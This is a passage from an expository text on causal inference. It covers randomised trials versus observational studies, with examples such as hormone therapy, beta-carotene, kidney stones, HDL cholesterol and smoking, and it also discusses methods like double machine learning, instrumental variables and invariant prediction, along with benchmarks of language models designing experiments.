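Many experiments combine the two methods. Fisher grouped neighbouring plots into blocks and randomised the treatments within each block. Comparing plots within a block removed the large differences in soil, and randomisation prevented the remaining differences from systematically favouring one treatment. Similarly, a physicist who suspects a drift can randomise the order of the measurements. Medical researchers usually need randomisation because patients vary too much to be treated as copies of each other and often can't return to their earlier state.

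### What observations leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues place an experiment's results in a hierarchy of three kinds of question. Questions at the lowest level are about association, such as how many people who take a drug survive. Those at the next level are about what would happen if someone set a variable, such as how many people would survive if everyone took the drug. Those at the highest level are about what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

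The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that, for almost every system, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. Observational data alone therefore almost never determine what an intervention would do. "Almost" here means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over systems has zero probability of being an exception. The researchers also show that there are no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention.

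Whatever system produced the data, the proof constructs another system that produces exactly the same observations. If the measured variables are related, a single hidden variable drives all of them in the constructed system, and none of them affects any other.

A missing correlation does not rule out a causal effect, just as a strong correlation does not establish one. Suppose half of patients get a treatment, half recover, and recovery is independent of treatment. The treatment might do nothing, but a rival explanation in which it works can fit the same data. Suppose each patient has two hidden coin flips. Patients whose flips match get the treatment, and patients whose first flip is heads recover with or without it. The treatment would also cure patients with tails and then heads, but they never receive it because their flips don't match. The observations are the same as before, yet treating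 everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

The theorem applies when the researcher will not rule out any system in advance. Researchers may still be able to identify a causal effect from observations if they can defend an assumption, such as the absence of hidden confounders, or if they find a natural experiment in which circumstances assigned the treatment almost at random.

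### Hormone therapy and heart disease

By the 1990s many doctors were prescribing hormones to women after menopause, partly to protect their hearts. Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which follows US nurses through regular questionnaires. In 2000, Francine Grodstein and colleagues reported on 70,533 postmenopausal nurses. After adjusting for age, smoking and other known risks, they found that women taking hormones had a 39% lower rate of major coronary events than women who had never taken them.

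Researchers in the Women's Health Initiative, a US government programme, tested this with a randomised trial. Between 1993 and 1998 they assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill containing oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. They planned to follow the women for about 8.5 years but stopped in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, mainly because more women in the hormone group had developed breast cancer.

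The hormone group also had more coronary heart disease, at about 37 cases per 10,000 women a year compared with 30 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). In the final analysis in 2003 it was 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), and for the first year alone it was 1.81.

One explanation for the reversal is confounding. Women who chose to take hormones tended to be richer, better educated and healthier. In 2004 Debbie Lawlor and colleagues argued that much of the apparent protection could be due to social position over a woman's whole life, which the observational studies had measured poorly.

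Another explanation is timing. The nurses had mostly started hormones around menopause, whereas the women in the trial were 63 on average when it began. Hormones might slow the early stages of arterial disease but do harm once the disease is established. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone and divided the women by the time since menopause:

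| Years since menopause | Ratio of coronary disease rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 | 0.50 to 1.16 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 | 0.84 to 1.45 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 | 1.03 to 1.58 |

If timing made no difference, a trend this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time, too often to meet the researchers' criterion for statistical significance. The result for women who had recently reached menopause is compatible with a benefit, no effect or slight harm. The trend was weaker when the researchers grouped the women by age instead.

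Miguel Hernán and another group of colleagues suggested in 2008 that the analysis of the nurses' data was also to blame. Comparing current users with women who never used hormones leaves out many of those who started, fell ill and stopped, which hides the early harm. They instead treated the data like a trial, comparing women who started hormones with similar women who didn't, from the date of starting. The ratio was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 overall. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others.

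These figures resemble the trial's, although their confidence intervals are wide. Hernán's group could adjust for the same measured variables as earlier researchers, so their result suggests that unmeasured confounding explains less of the reversal than many had assumed.

Later evidence leaves the timing question open. The ELITE trial, published in 2016, assigned 643 women to oestrogen or placebo. Oestrogen slowed the thickening of an artery wall in women less than six years past menopause, but not in those at least ten years past it. Artery thickness is only a proxy for heart attacks, which are so rare soon after menopause that measuring them directly would take a huge trial. If 20 in 10,000 women had a coronary event each year, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 women for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.76.

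### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

People who eat more fruit and vegetables get less lung cancer, as do people with more beta-carotene in their blood. The body converts beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, into vitamin A. In 1981 Richard Peto and colleagues asked in *Nature* whether beta-carotene could substantially reduce cancer rates, and cautioned that the correlation might have other causes.

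The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention Study assigned 29,133 male smokers in Finland, aged 50 to 69, to beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or neither. After five to eight years, 474 of the men taking beta-carotene had developed lung cancer, compared with 402 of a similar number not taking it. The rate was 18% higher with beta-carotene (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%).

A US trial, CARET, gave a larger dose of beta-carotene, together with vitamin A, to people at high risk of lung cancer. Its 18,314 participants were smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. The researchers stopped the trial 21 months early, in January 1996, because lung cancer was 28% more common among those taking the supplements.

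The old correlation also appeared in the Finnish data, where men who did not receive supplements were less likely to develop lung cancer if they had entered the trial with more beta-carotene in their diet or blood. The two results do not conflict. Eating vegetables raises beta-carotene in the blood and smoking lowers it, so a high level can be a proxy for a healthier life. The pills raised the level without changing anything else about how the men lived.

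The trials tested beta-carotene pills rather than diets. The pills in the Finnish trial raised the amount of beta-carotene in the blood more than tenfold, far more than most diets could. The results therefore give no reason to avoid carrots, and they cannot show whether something else in vegetables protects against cancer.

### Chance imbalance

The philosopher John Worrall objected in 2002, in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, that randomisation does not guarantee balanced groups. A trial happens once, and balance on average over hypothetical repetitions does not ensure balance in that trial. Indefinitely many factors could also be unbalanced. If 100 independent factors each have a 5% chance of a noticeable imbalance, the chance that at least one is noticeably unbalanced is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. Worrall accepts that random assignment stops doctors from steering healthier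 patients towards a favoured treatment, but thinks other methods can do this too.

The statistician Stephen Senn replied in *Seven Myths of Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2013) that a valid trial doesn't need every influence to be balanced. An imbalance matters only through its effect on the outcome, and imbalances that favour different groups partly offset each other. With n patients in each group and an outcome of variance σ², the difference in means has a standard error of √(2σ²/n), however many influences contribute to that variance. With 500 patients per group, this is about 0.06σ. The confidence interval already allows for imbalances of this size.

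Senn's reply works less well when a few participants have extreme outcomes, as the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright point out in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). If one participant in a trial of small loans becomes a millionaire, the group containing that person will have the higher average, and the usual standard error may be badly wrong. Fisher's method of counting the possible assignments still gives a valid test of whether the treatment had any effect on anyone, but not a reliable estimate of the average effect. Researchers can balance known influences in advance, as Fisher did with blocks, and repeat the trial.

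### Other populations

Deaton and Cartwright's second main objection is that a correct result in one population may not hold in another. Cartwright has discussed class sizes as an example. In Tennessee in the 1980s, young pupils randomly assigned to classes of 13 to 17 learned more than those assigned to classes of 22 to 25. When California cut class sizes across the state from 1996, the results were disappointing. The state had to find many extra teachers and classrooms quickly, and some of the new teachers lacked full qualifications.

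The invented drug shows how large the problem can be. If a share r of patients is resistant, the drug's average effect on survival is

$$0.3\,r - 0.3\,(1-r) = 0.6\,r - 0.3$$

This is −15 points when a quarter of patients are resistant and +15 points when three quarters are. Advice based on a perfect trial in one of these populations would be wrong for the other.

If researchers know that the effect depends on resistance and can measure it, they can estimate the effect separately for resistant and other patients, then weight the results by each group's share of the new population. But to learn which characteristics matter, they need knowledge of the mechanism or further trials in different places. In a third trial of beta-carotene, the Physicians' Health Study, 22,071 US doctors took beta-carotene or a placebo for about 12 years, and the two groups had almost the same number of lung cancers.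 Only 11% of the doctors smoked at the start, which may be why they escaped the harm seen in the Finnish and CARET trials. Results from observational studies may also fail to apply to a new population, and they can be wrong about the population studied.

### Averages that hide differences

An average can also hide opposite effects within one population. A trial of the invented drug would correctly show that it lowers survival by 15 points on average, and a regulator might ban it. But doctors had been giving the drug mostly to resistant patients, and survival under that practice was 44%. The ban would lower it to 40%.

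Researchers can look for such differences by comparing subgroups, but making many comparisons can easily produce chance results. In the 1988 ISIS-2 trial, aspirin clearly reduced deaths among 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. To show how subgroups can mislead, the researchers divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few plausible subgroups before the trial and testing any surprising result in new patients.

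A randomised trial, however large, can fail to show whether a treatment affects individual patients. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give an example with two possible outcomes. Suppose half of patients recover only if they are treated, and the other half only if they are not. A trial would show a 50% recovery rate in both the treated and untreated groups. A treatment with no effect on anyone could produce the same result, and the trial cannot distinguish the two cases if no measurable characteristic separates the two kinds of patient.

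This is the upper step of the causal hierarchy, from what happens under an intervention to what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify this step in general. For stable conditions such as chronic pain, doctors can partly get round the problem with the laboratory's method of switching the treatment on and off several times in the same patient, but this does not help when the outcome is death.

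### Experiments chosen by AI

Language models can now design experiments as well as analyse data. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulated worlds, where they know the right answer. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 worlds with unusual laws of motion, such as forces that change over time or come from invisible particles. A model places particles, receives noisy measurements of their paths, and then submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. Another language model marks the explanation using a rubric written by people. The first model passes if its predictions are accurate and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

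The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed only 22% on a single attempt. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 chose a law early and then adjusted the numbers to fit. Both models did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones, while open-weight models gained little from choosing. Even the two strongest models struggled with worlds that had hidden particles or extra dimensions.

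Those models had been told that there was an unfamiliar law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint. It placed 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them to explore freely. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law, such as two balls rising when they are close together. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the whole law, including when it applies, and support it with the model's own experiments.

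GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. GPT-6-Astra's evidence supported its claims 97.6% of the time, but the claims usually covered only part of the law. In one room, for example, it reported that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, without working out how the force depended on distance. When Yang and colleagues told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

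GPT-6-Astra chose some of its experiments well. In one room, red and blue balls changed colour when they collided. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping to the other colour. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, since a swap would leave both red and a flip would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which ruled out a flip.

In a room with ordinary physics, DeepSeek-Flash pushed a ball equally hard on two surfaces and concluded that the surface where it rolled farther had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed was a possible confounder. Across all the models, the judge rejected 36% of reports from this room for false or unsupported claims.

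*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely where such failures begin. Models had to find which variables directly influence an outcome, using a limited budget for observations and experiments. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. In each experiment, the program randomly divided the cases into two groups, which removed confounding.

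Randomly assigning a variable is not enough to show whether its effect is direct. Suppose each unit increase in X raises M by one unit, each unit increase in M raises Y by two, and X has no direct effect on Y. Randomising X shows an effect of 2 on Y per unit of X, all of which passes through M. Showing that X has no direct effect also requires holding M fixed experimentally.

Few of the models did this reliably. On one set of 15 problems, two of six models ran about ten experiments per problem with the other variables held fixed, while the other four ran at most one. Success depended on the experiments as well as on reasoning. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from experiments that held the other variables fixed, it found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 problems, compared with 9 when the experiments let those variables vary. Across 3,802 attempts at problems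 with linear effects, 94.4% of traceable errors arose in the design of experiments.

On problems with linear effects, a budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because the model could test more variables. It still ran an experiment with the other variables held fixed in only 15% of attempts. Limiting how much data the model could collect at once raised the share of attempts with such an experiment from 22% to 73%, and the success rate from 21% to 64%. Written instructions also led three models to hold other variables fixed, but these models still fell short of GPT-6 Astra, which solved every problem in the set without such help, so not all language models have this weakness. The problems contained no hidden variables, which made them easier than most real ones in that respect.

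People also benefit from choosing their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults who could test any combination of objects did well at finding rules that required several objects to act together, and they used a fairly small number of informative tests. Adults in earlier studies, who only watched demonstrations, found such rules hard.

Outside simulations, running experiments can be the slow part of research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But as analysis and writing became faster, the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck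 had moved to a later stage of research. The survey recruited participants through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Automated laboratories could help, but the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that they can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but testing a prediction about a protein's function requires making the protein and trying it in a living system.

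## Inferring causes when no experiment is possible

Researchers cannot move a star, rerun the climate of the last century or order people to smoke for 30 years. To estimate a causal effect from observational data, they have to replace random assignment with an assumption about how the data arose. The methods differ mainly in that assumption, and researchers have tested some of them by comparing their estimates with those from randomised trials.

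### Adjusting for a measured confounder

If researchers have measured the confounder Z, they can use the formula introduced earlier, known as the adjustment formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a keyhole operation in 83% of another 350. Success meant that after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. But surgeons mostly kept open surgery for patients with large stones, which are harder to treat:

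| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) | 51% |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) | 49% |
| All stones | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) | 100% |

Open surgery did better with small stones and with large ones, but worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The adjustment formula gives

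$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{open})) = 0.931 \times 0.51 + 0.730 \times 0.49 \approx 0.83$$

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{keyhole})) = 0.867 \times 0.51 + 0.688 \times 0.49 \approx 0.78$$

The two success rates have almost exactly swapped, but the adjusted difference of 5.4 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.4, so chance could still explain it.

The formula also assumes that stone size is the only confounder. *Confounding*, a post on the computer scientist Léon Bottou's website, gives the example of an experienced surgeon whose availability could have affected both the choice of operation and its result. The table doesn't show whether adjusting for the surgeon's availability would reverse the conclusion again. The formula also needs some patients with each treatment at every value of Z, a condition called overlap. The pneumonia records would lack overlap if no asthmatic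 patients had stayed at home.

### Choosing what to adjust for

We cannot tell from the table alone whether to adjust for size. If "small" and "large" had instead described the fragments left in the kidney a week after the operation, the same numbers would mean that the keyhole operation left small fragments in 77% of patients and open surgery in only 25%. Fragment size would then lie on the causal path from operation to outcome, so adjusting for it would hide the benefit. If there were also no confounders, the raw rates of 78% and 83% would be the right comparison.

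Pearl's back-door criterion states which variables are enough to hold fixed when estimating the effect of X on Y. X must not affect any of them, and together they must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Holding a confounder fixed blocks the path through it. A path through a collider, a variable affected by both of its neighbors on the path, is already blocked, and holding the collider fixed opens it.

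Even a variable that researchers measured before the treatment can be a collider. Let A and B be independent hidden variables, and let

$$X = A + e_X, \qquad Y = B + e_Y, \qquad Z = A + B + e_Z$$

where A, B and the noise terms all have variance 1. For example, A might be stress, which makes people drink more coffee (X), and B an inherited risk of heart disease (Y). Both make people visit the doctor more often (Z). Coffee has no effect on the heart in this system, and a regression of Y on X correctly gives a slope of 0. If the analyst adds Z, the coefficient of X becomes −0.2, and coffee appears to protect the heart. Among people who visit the doctor equally often, those under more stress tend to have a lower inherited risk.

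### Adjustment with flexible models

Stone size had only two values, but 30 yes-or-no confounders have more than a billion combinations, most of which describe no patient in the data. A flexible model can fill the gaps by learning how the outcome varies with the confounders. But such models smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, and any confounding they smooth away ends up in the estimated treatment effect.

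Double machine learning reduces this bias. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced it in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Split the cases into several groups.
2. For each group, use the other groups to train one model that predicts Y from the confounders and another that predicts X from them.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values of Y and X in the group left out.
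4. Regress what remains of Y on what remains of X.

For the two instruments in the warm room, the models would subtract the effect of temperature from both readings. Only independent noise would remain, so the slope would be 0.

To see why two models are better than one, suppose that Y = θX + g(Z) + e, where θ is the causal effect. Let V be the part of X that Z cannot predict, and let a and b be the errors in the predictions of Y and X. In a large sample, the estimate differs from θ by

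$$\frac{E[ab] - \theta\,E[b^2]}{E[V^2] + E[b^2]}$$

The errors enter the estimate only as products of two small numbers. If θ is 0, V has variance 1, and both errors are typically 0.1, then the estimate is off by at most 0.01. An estimate from a single model of g(Z), with errors of the same size, could be off by 0.05 if Z explained half the variance of X.

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested double machine learning on 9,915 real records of household characteristics, with simulated outcomes in which eligibility for a pension plan raised a household's assets by $6,889 on average. The method's estimates were off by $47 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.5% of the time. When they used the same kind of model only to predict assets, the average error was $595 and the intervals contained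 the true effect 83% of the time.

The choice of model can still change the estimate greatly. Ahrens and colleagues estimated how the pay offered for an online task affects the time until somebody completes it. Twelve models gave coefficients from −3.9 to 2.1. The extremes came from neural networks that predicted badly, and the three models that predicted best all gave values between −0.06 and −0.04.

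Good predictions show that the models have captured the measured confounders, but not that every confounder was measured. If nobody had recorded the room temperature, the models could not remove its effect from either needle's reading, and the slope would stay at 1 however flexible the models were.

### Adjusted estimates compared with trials

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether statistical adjustment could reproduce the results of a randomised trial of a US job-training programme. The trial showed that training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and applied the statistical methods of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. The groups had been very different before the training. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975,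 while men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 or $19,000, depending on the survey.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated LaLonde's exercise with modern methods, including double machine learning. For a much-studied subset of the men, the trial's estimate was $1,794. Unadjusted comparisons with the surveys suggested that training had reduced earnings by $8,497 or $15,204, depending on the survey. Several modern methods came close to the trial's estimate with one survey, but with the other the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. For LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern estimates were still negative.

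Even the successes may have been lucky. Imbens and Xu ran a negative control, a test in which no real effect is possible, so any effect found reveals an error. They estimated the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The trial data gave an estimate close to zero, but every method that used the surveys gave a large negative estimate. An investigator without a trial could have run the same test and learned not to trust the adjustment. A study of lottery winners, which had six years of earlier earnings to adjust for, passed a similar test.

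Richer data need not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 randomised trials of advertisements on Facebook, with more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. They compared people who saw an advertisement with people who were eligible to see it but did not, adjusted for those features, and checked the result against the trial. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the advertisements increased an action:

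| Action | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching on the chance of seeing the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching but still overstated the median effect on final steps almost fivefold. Facebook chooses each advertisement in an instant auction, partly by predicting who will respond, and does not normally keep all the data behind that choice. Gordon and colleagues therefore attribute the errors more to the data than to the models.

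Adjustment has worked better in medicine when researchers compared similar patients who had started different drugs. In 2023 Shirley Wang and colleagues used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. The correlation between their estimates and the trials' results was 0.82 overall, and 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely.

### Instruments and natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes avoid measuring the confounder by finding an instrument, a variable G that works like a partial coin toss. It has to change X, share no cause with Y, and affect Y only through X. The estimated effect is then

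$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(G, X)}$$

For example, suppose X = G + Z + e<sub>X</sub> and Y = bX + 2Z + e<sub>Y</sub>, where Z is unmeasured and G, Z, e<sub>X</sub> and e<sub>Y</sub> are independent with variance 1. An ordinary regression of Y on X gives a slope of b + 2/3. But Cov(G, Y) is b and Cov(G, X) is 1, so dividing the first by the second gives b.

A natural experiment can supply the instrument. During the Vietnam War, the US government drew birth dates in a lottery to decide which young men to call up first. In 1990 Joshua Angrist used the draw to estimate how military service affected later earnings. Among white men born in 1950, those with lottery numbers low enough for the draft were 15.9 percentage points more likely to have served than those with higher numbers, and in 1981 they earned $436 less on average. Dividing $436 by 0.159 gives a loss of about $2,740 for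 each man who served because of the lottery. The figure may not apply to volunteers, who would have served whatever their number.

The lottery was random, but a low number could also affect earnings in ways other than through military service. For instance, some men stayed at university to avoid the draft, and a degree may have raised their pay. Dividing by 0.159 magnifies any such effect, so a direct gain of $100 would shift the estimate by about $630. This magnification is greater when an instrument has a smaller effect on the supposed cause.

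### HDL cholesterol and heart attacks

People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks. They also tend to be slimmer and to smoke less, so the correlation may not be causal. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic variants as instruments. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of most genes at random, before the child takes up any habits.

Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a variant of the gene LIPG that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers had more HDL but similar levels of other known risk factors. If HDL itself protected the heart as much as the correlation suggested, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.87). In a comparison of 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval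 0.88 to 1.11).

They also combined 14 variants linked to HDL into a score. As a check that the method could detect a real cause, they built another score for LDL cholesterol, which trials of LDL-lowering drugs had already shown to be harmful:

| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio from observed levels | Odds ratio from genetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
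| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The LDL check succeeded. The HDL interval excludes the observed ratio of 0.62 but not a moderate benefit. Drug trials were consistent with the genetic results. According to *CANHEART*, several large trials of drugs that raise HDL had found no improvement in patients' outcomes. A 2017 trial of another such drug, anacetrapib, did find 9% fewer major coronary events, but the drug also lowered LDL, which probably accounts for the benefit.

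Later genetic work has made the case less clear. The main danger in Mendelian randomisation is that a variant may affect the disease through something other than the trait being studied. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, found that 47% of HDL variants also affected triglycerides, another blood fat, and that 31% affected body mass, diabetes or blood pressure. After they adjusted for all of these and LDL, a one standard deviation increase in HDL was still associated with an odds ratio of 0.87 for coronary disease. In their larger data, even the LIPG variant was associated with lower risk (odds ratio 0.90).

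Thomas and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on which gene raises HDL and how. "Raising HDL" may therefore not be a single intervention, just as moving a thermometer's needle by hand differs from heating the room. The genetic evidence still counts strongly against the idea that any increase in HDL will prevent heart attacks.

### Relations that hold across environments

Researchers can also look for causes by comparing data from several environments, because an outcome's relation to its causes tends to be more stable than its relation to a proxy. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used this idea to develop a test called invariant causal prediction. It tries every possible set of inputs, keeps the sets whose relation to the outcome is the same in all environments, and reports only the inputs found in every set it keeps.

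Take the earlier example in which rainfall wets the soil and a probe measures the wetness. Suppose a second site has more variable rain, with variance 4 instead of 1, and a noisier probe, with noise variance 1 instead of 0.25:

| Inputs | First site | Second site | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wetness has variance 2 | Wetness has variance 5 | No |
| Rainfall | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Yes |
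| Probe | Slope 0.89 | Slope 0.83 | No |
| Rainfall and probe | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | No |

Only rainfall passes, so the test correctly identifies it as the cause. If the sites differed only in the probe's noise, the empty set would pass too, because wetness would have variance 2 at both. No input would then belong to every passing set, so the test would identify no cause. The test is designed to be cautious, and at the 95% level it has at most a 5% chance of identifying a variable that is not a direct cause, provided there are no hidden confounders and the environments do not affect the outcome directly. The second condition would fail if one site had better drainage. Testing every set becomes impractical when there are many inputs.

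Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, brings the idea to neural networks. In its practical version, training looks for a prediction φ that makes the following sum small:

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\varphi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\varphi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here R<sup>e</sup> is the average error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when rescaling the prediction by a constant cannot reduce the error in that environment. The predictor that uses only rainfall has a derivative of zero at both sites. The predictor with weights 0.2 and 0.8 has a derivative of zero at the first site but 0.96 at the second, so it incurs a penalty.

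A false predictor can also have a penalty of zero. The probe's reading minus half the rainfall has a derivative of zero at both sites. Its errors at the two sites add up to 2.5, more than the 2 for rainfall alone, so the method still chooses rainfall. But if the noise in the wetness had variance 2 instead of 1, the total for rainfall would rise to 4 while the false predictor's stayed at 2.5, and training with a strong penalty would choose the false predictor. Invariant causal prediction would reject it because its error variance is 0.5 at one site and 2 at the other.

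In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared invariant risk minimisation and other methods for coping with new environments on seven image collections, using the same network and tuning effort for each method. None beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point on average. In 2021 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues explained part of this result by proving that, even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimisation can fail unless there are more environments than unstable features. Most data sets have only a handful of environments. On WILDS, another 2021 benchmark, which used real changes such as new hospitals and new countries, the methods again showed little or no gain over ordinary training in most cases.

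Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a model can be reliable in every environment only if it encodes causal structure, and recommends invariant risk minimisation. The proof treats any feature with a stable relation to the outcome as causal, but a stable relation isn't always causal. If the two sites differed only in their rainfall, the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would be the same at both, although the probe has no effect on the soil. Stability across a few environments is useful evidence about a cause, but its strength depends on how varied the environments are.

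### Causes in time series

A cause comes before its effect, so records over time contain extra information about the direction of causation. In 1969 Clive Granger proposed that X causes Y, in a limited sense, if the past of X improves a forecast of Y that already uses all other available information. In practice, the forecast can use only the series that researchers recorded.

A missing series can mislead them. Suppose a weather front Z reaches one town after a day and another after two, and people buy umbrellas when it arrives:

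$$X_t = Z_{t-1} + e_X, \qquad Y_t = Z_{t-2} + e_Y$$

If each day's Z is independent and all the terms have variance 1, regressing the second town's sales on the first town's sales from the day before gives a slope of 0.5. Sales in the first town improve the forecast of sales in the second, but giving away umbrellas in the first town would not affect sales in the second. Adding the weather to the regression reduces the slope to 0.

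PCMCI, which Jakob Runge and colleagues published in 2019, is a common method for data with many time series. For each variable, the algorithm starts with the past values of all the variables and discards those that become independent of that variable once certain others are held fixed. It then retests each possible link while holding fixed the remaining candidate causes of both variables. This limits false links between series that only depend on their own past, a common problem with climate records.

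The basic method assumes that researchers have recorded every common cause, that the causal relations stay the same over time, and that causes take at least one time step to act. The last assumption failed in the climate data, which were saved every three hours, because storms moistened the upper air within a single time step.

The method also assumes that a real effect produces a correlation in the data. A perfect thermostat violates this assumption. The heater works harder on cold days and keeps the room at exactly 20 °C, so its output has no correlation with the room's temperature. An algorithm would conclude that the heater does not warm the room.

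Researchers often evaluate causal discovery methods on simulated data, which can contain a shortcut to the right answer. In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues pointed out that in many simulations of systems without a time order, each variable adds noise to what it receives from its causes, so variance grows from cause to effect. Sorting the variables by variance and then running regressions matched the performance of some leading methods. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, sorting lost its advantage and those leading methods did much worse. In real data, variance depends on the units of measurement, which don't indicate which variable causes which.

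### Smoking and lung cancer

When researchers cannot rule out a hidden confounder, they can calculate how strong it would have to be. The best-known case is the dispute over smoking. By the 1950s, several large studies had found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Ronald Fisher, who had introduced randomisation at Rothamsted, objected that nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke. He suggested that some inherited trait might cause both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes.

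In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what that would require. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p<sub>1</sub> of smokers and a smaller share p<sub>0</sub> of non-smokers carry it, the ratio of their risks is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,p_1}{1 + (k-1)\,p_0}$$

The risk ratio that a gene could create between smokers and non-smokers is never greater than k, the factor by which the gene multiplies the risk, or p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>, the gene's frequency among smokers divided by its frequency among non-smokers. To produce a ninefold risk, the gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, 108% of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible. Even if 90% of smokers and only 5% of non-smokers carried it, it would have to multiply the risk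 by about 19.

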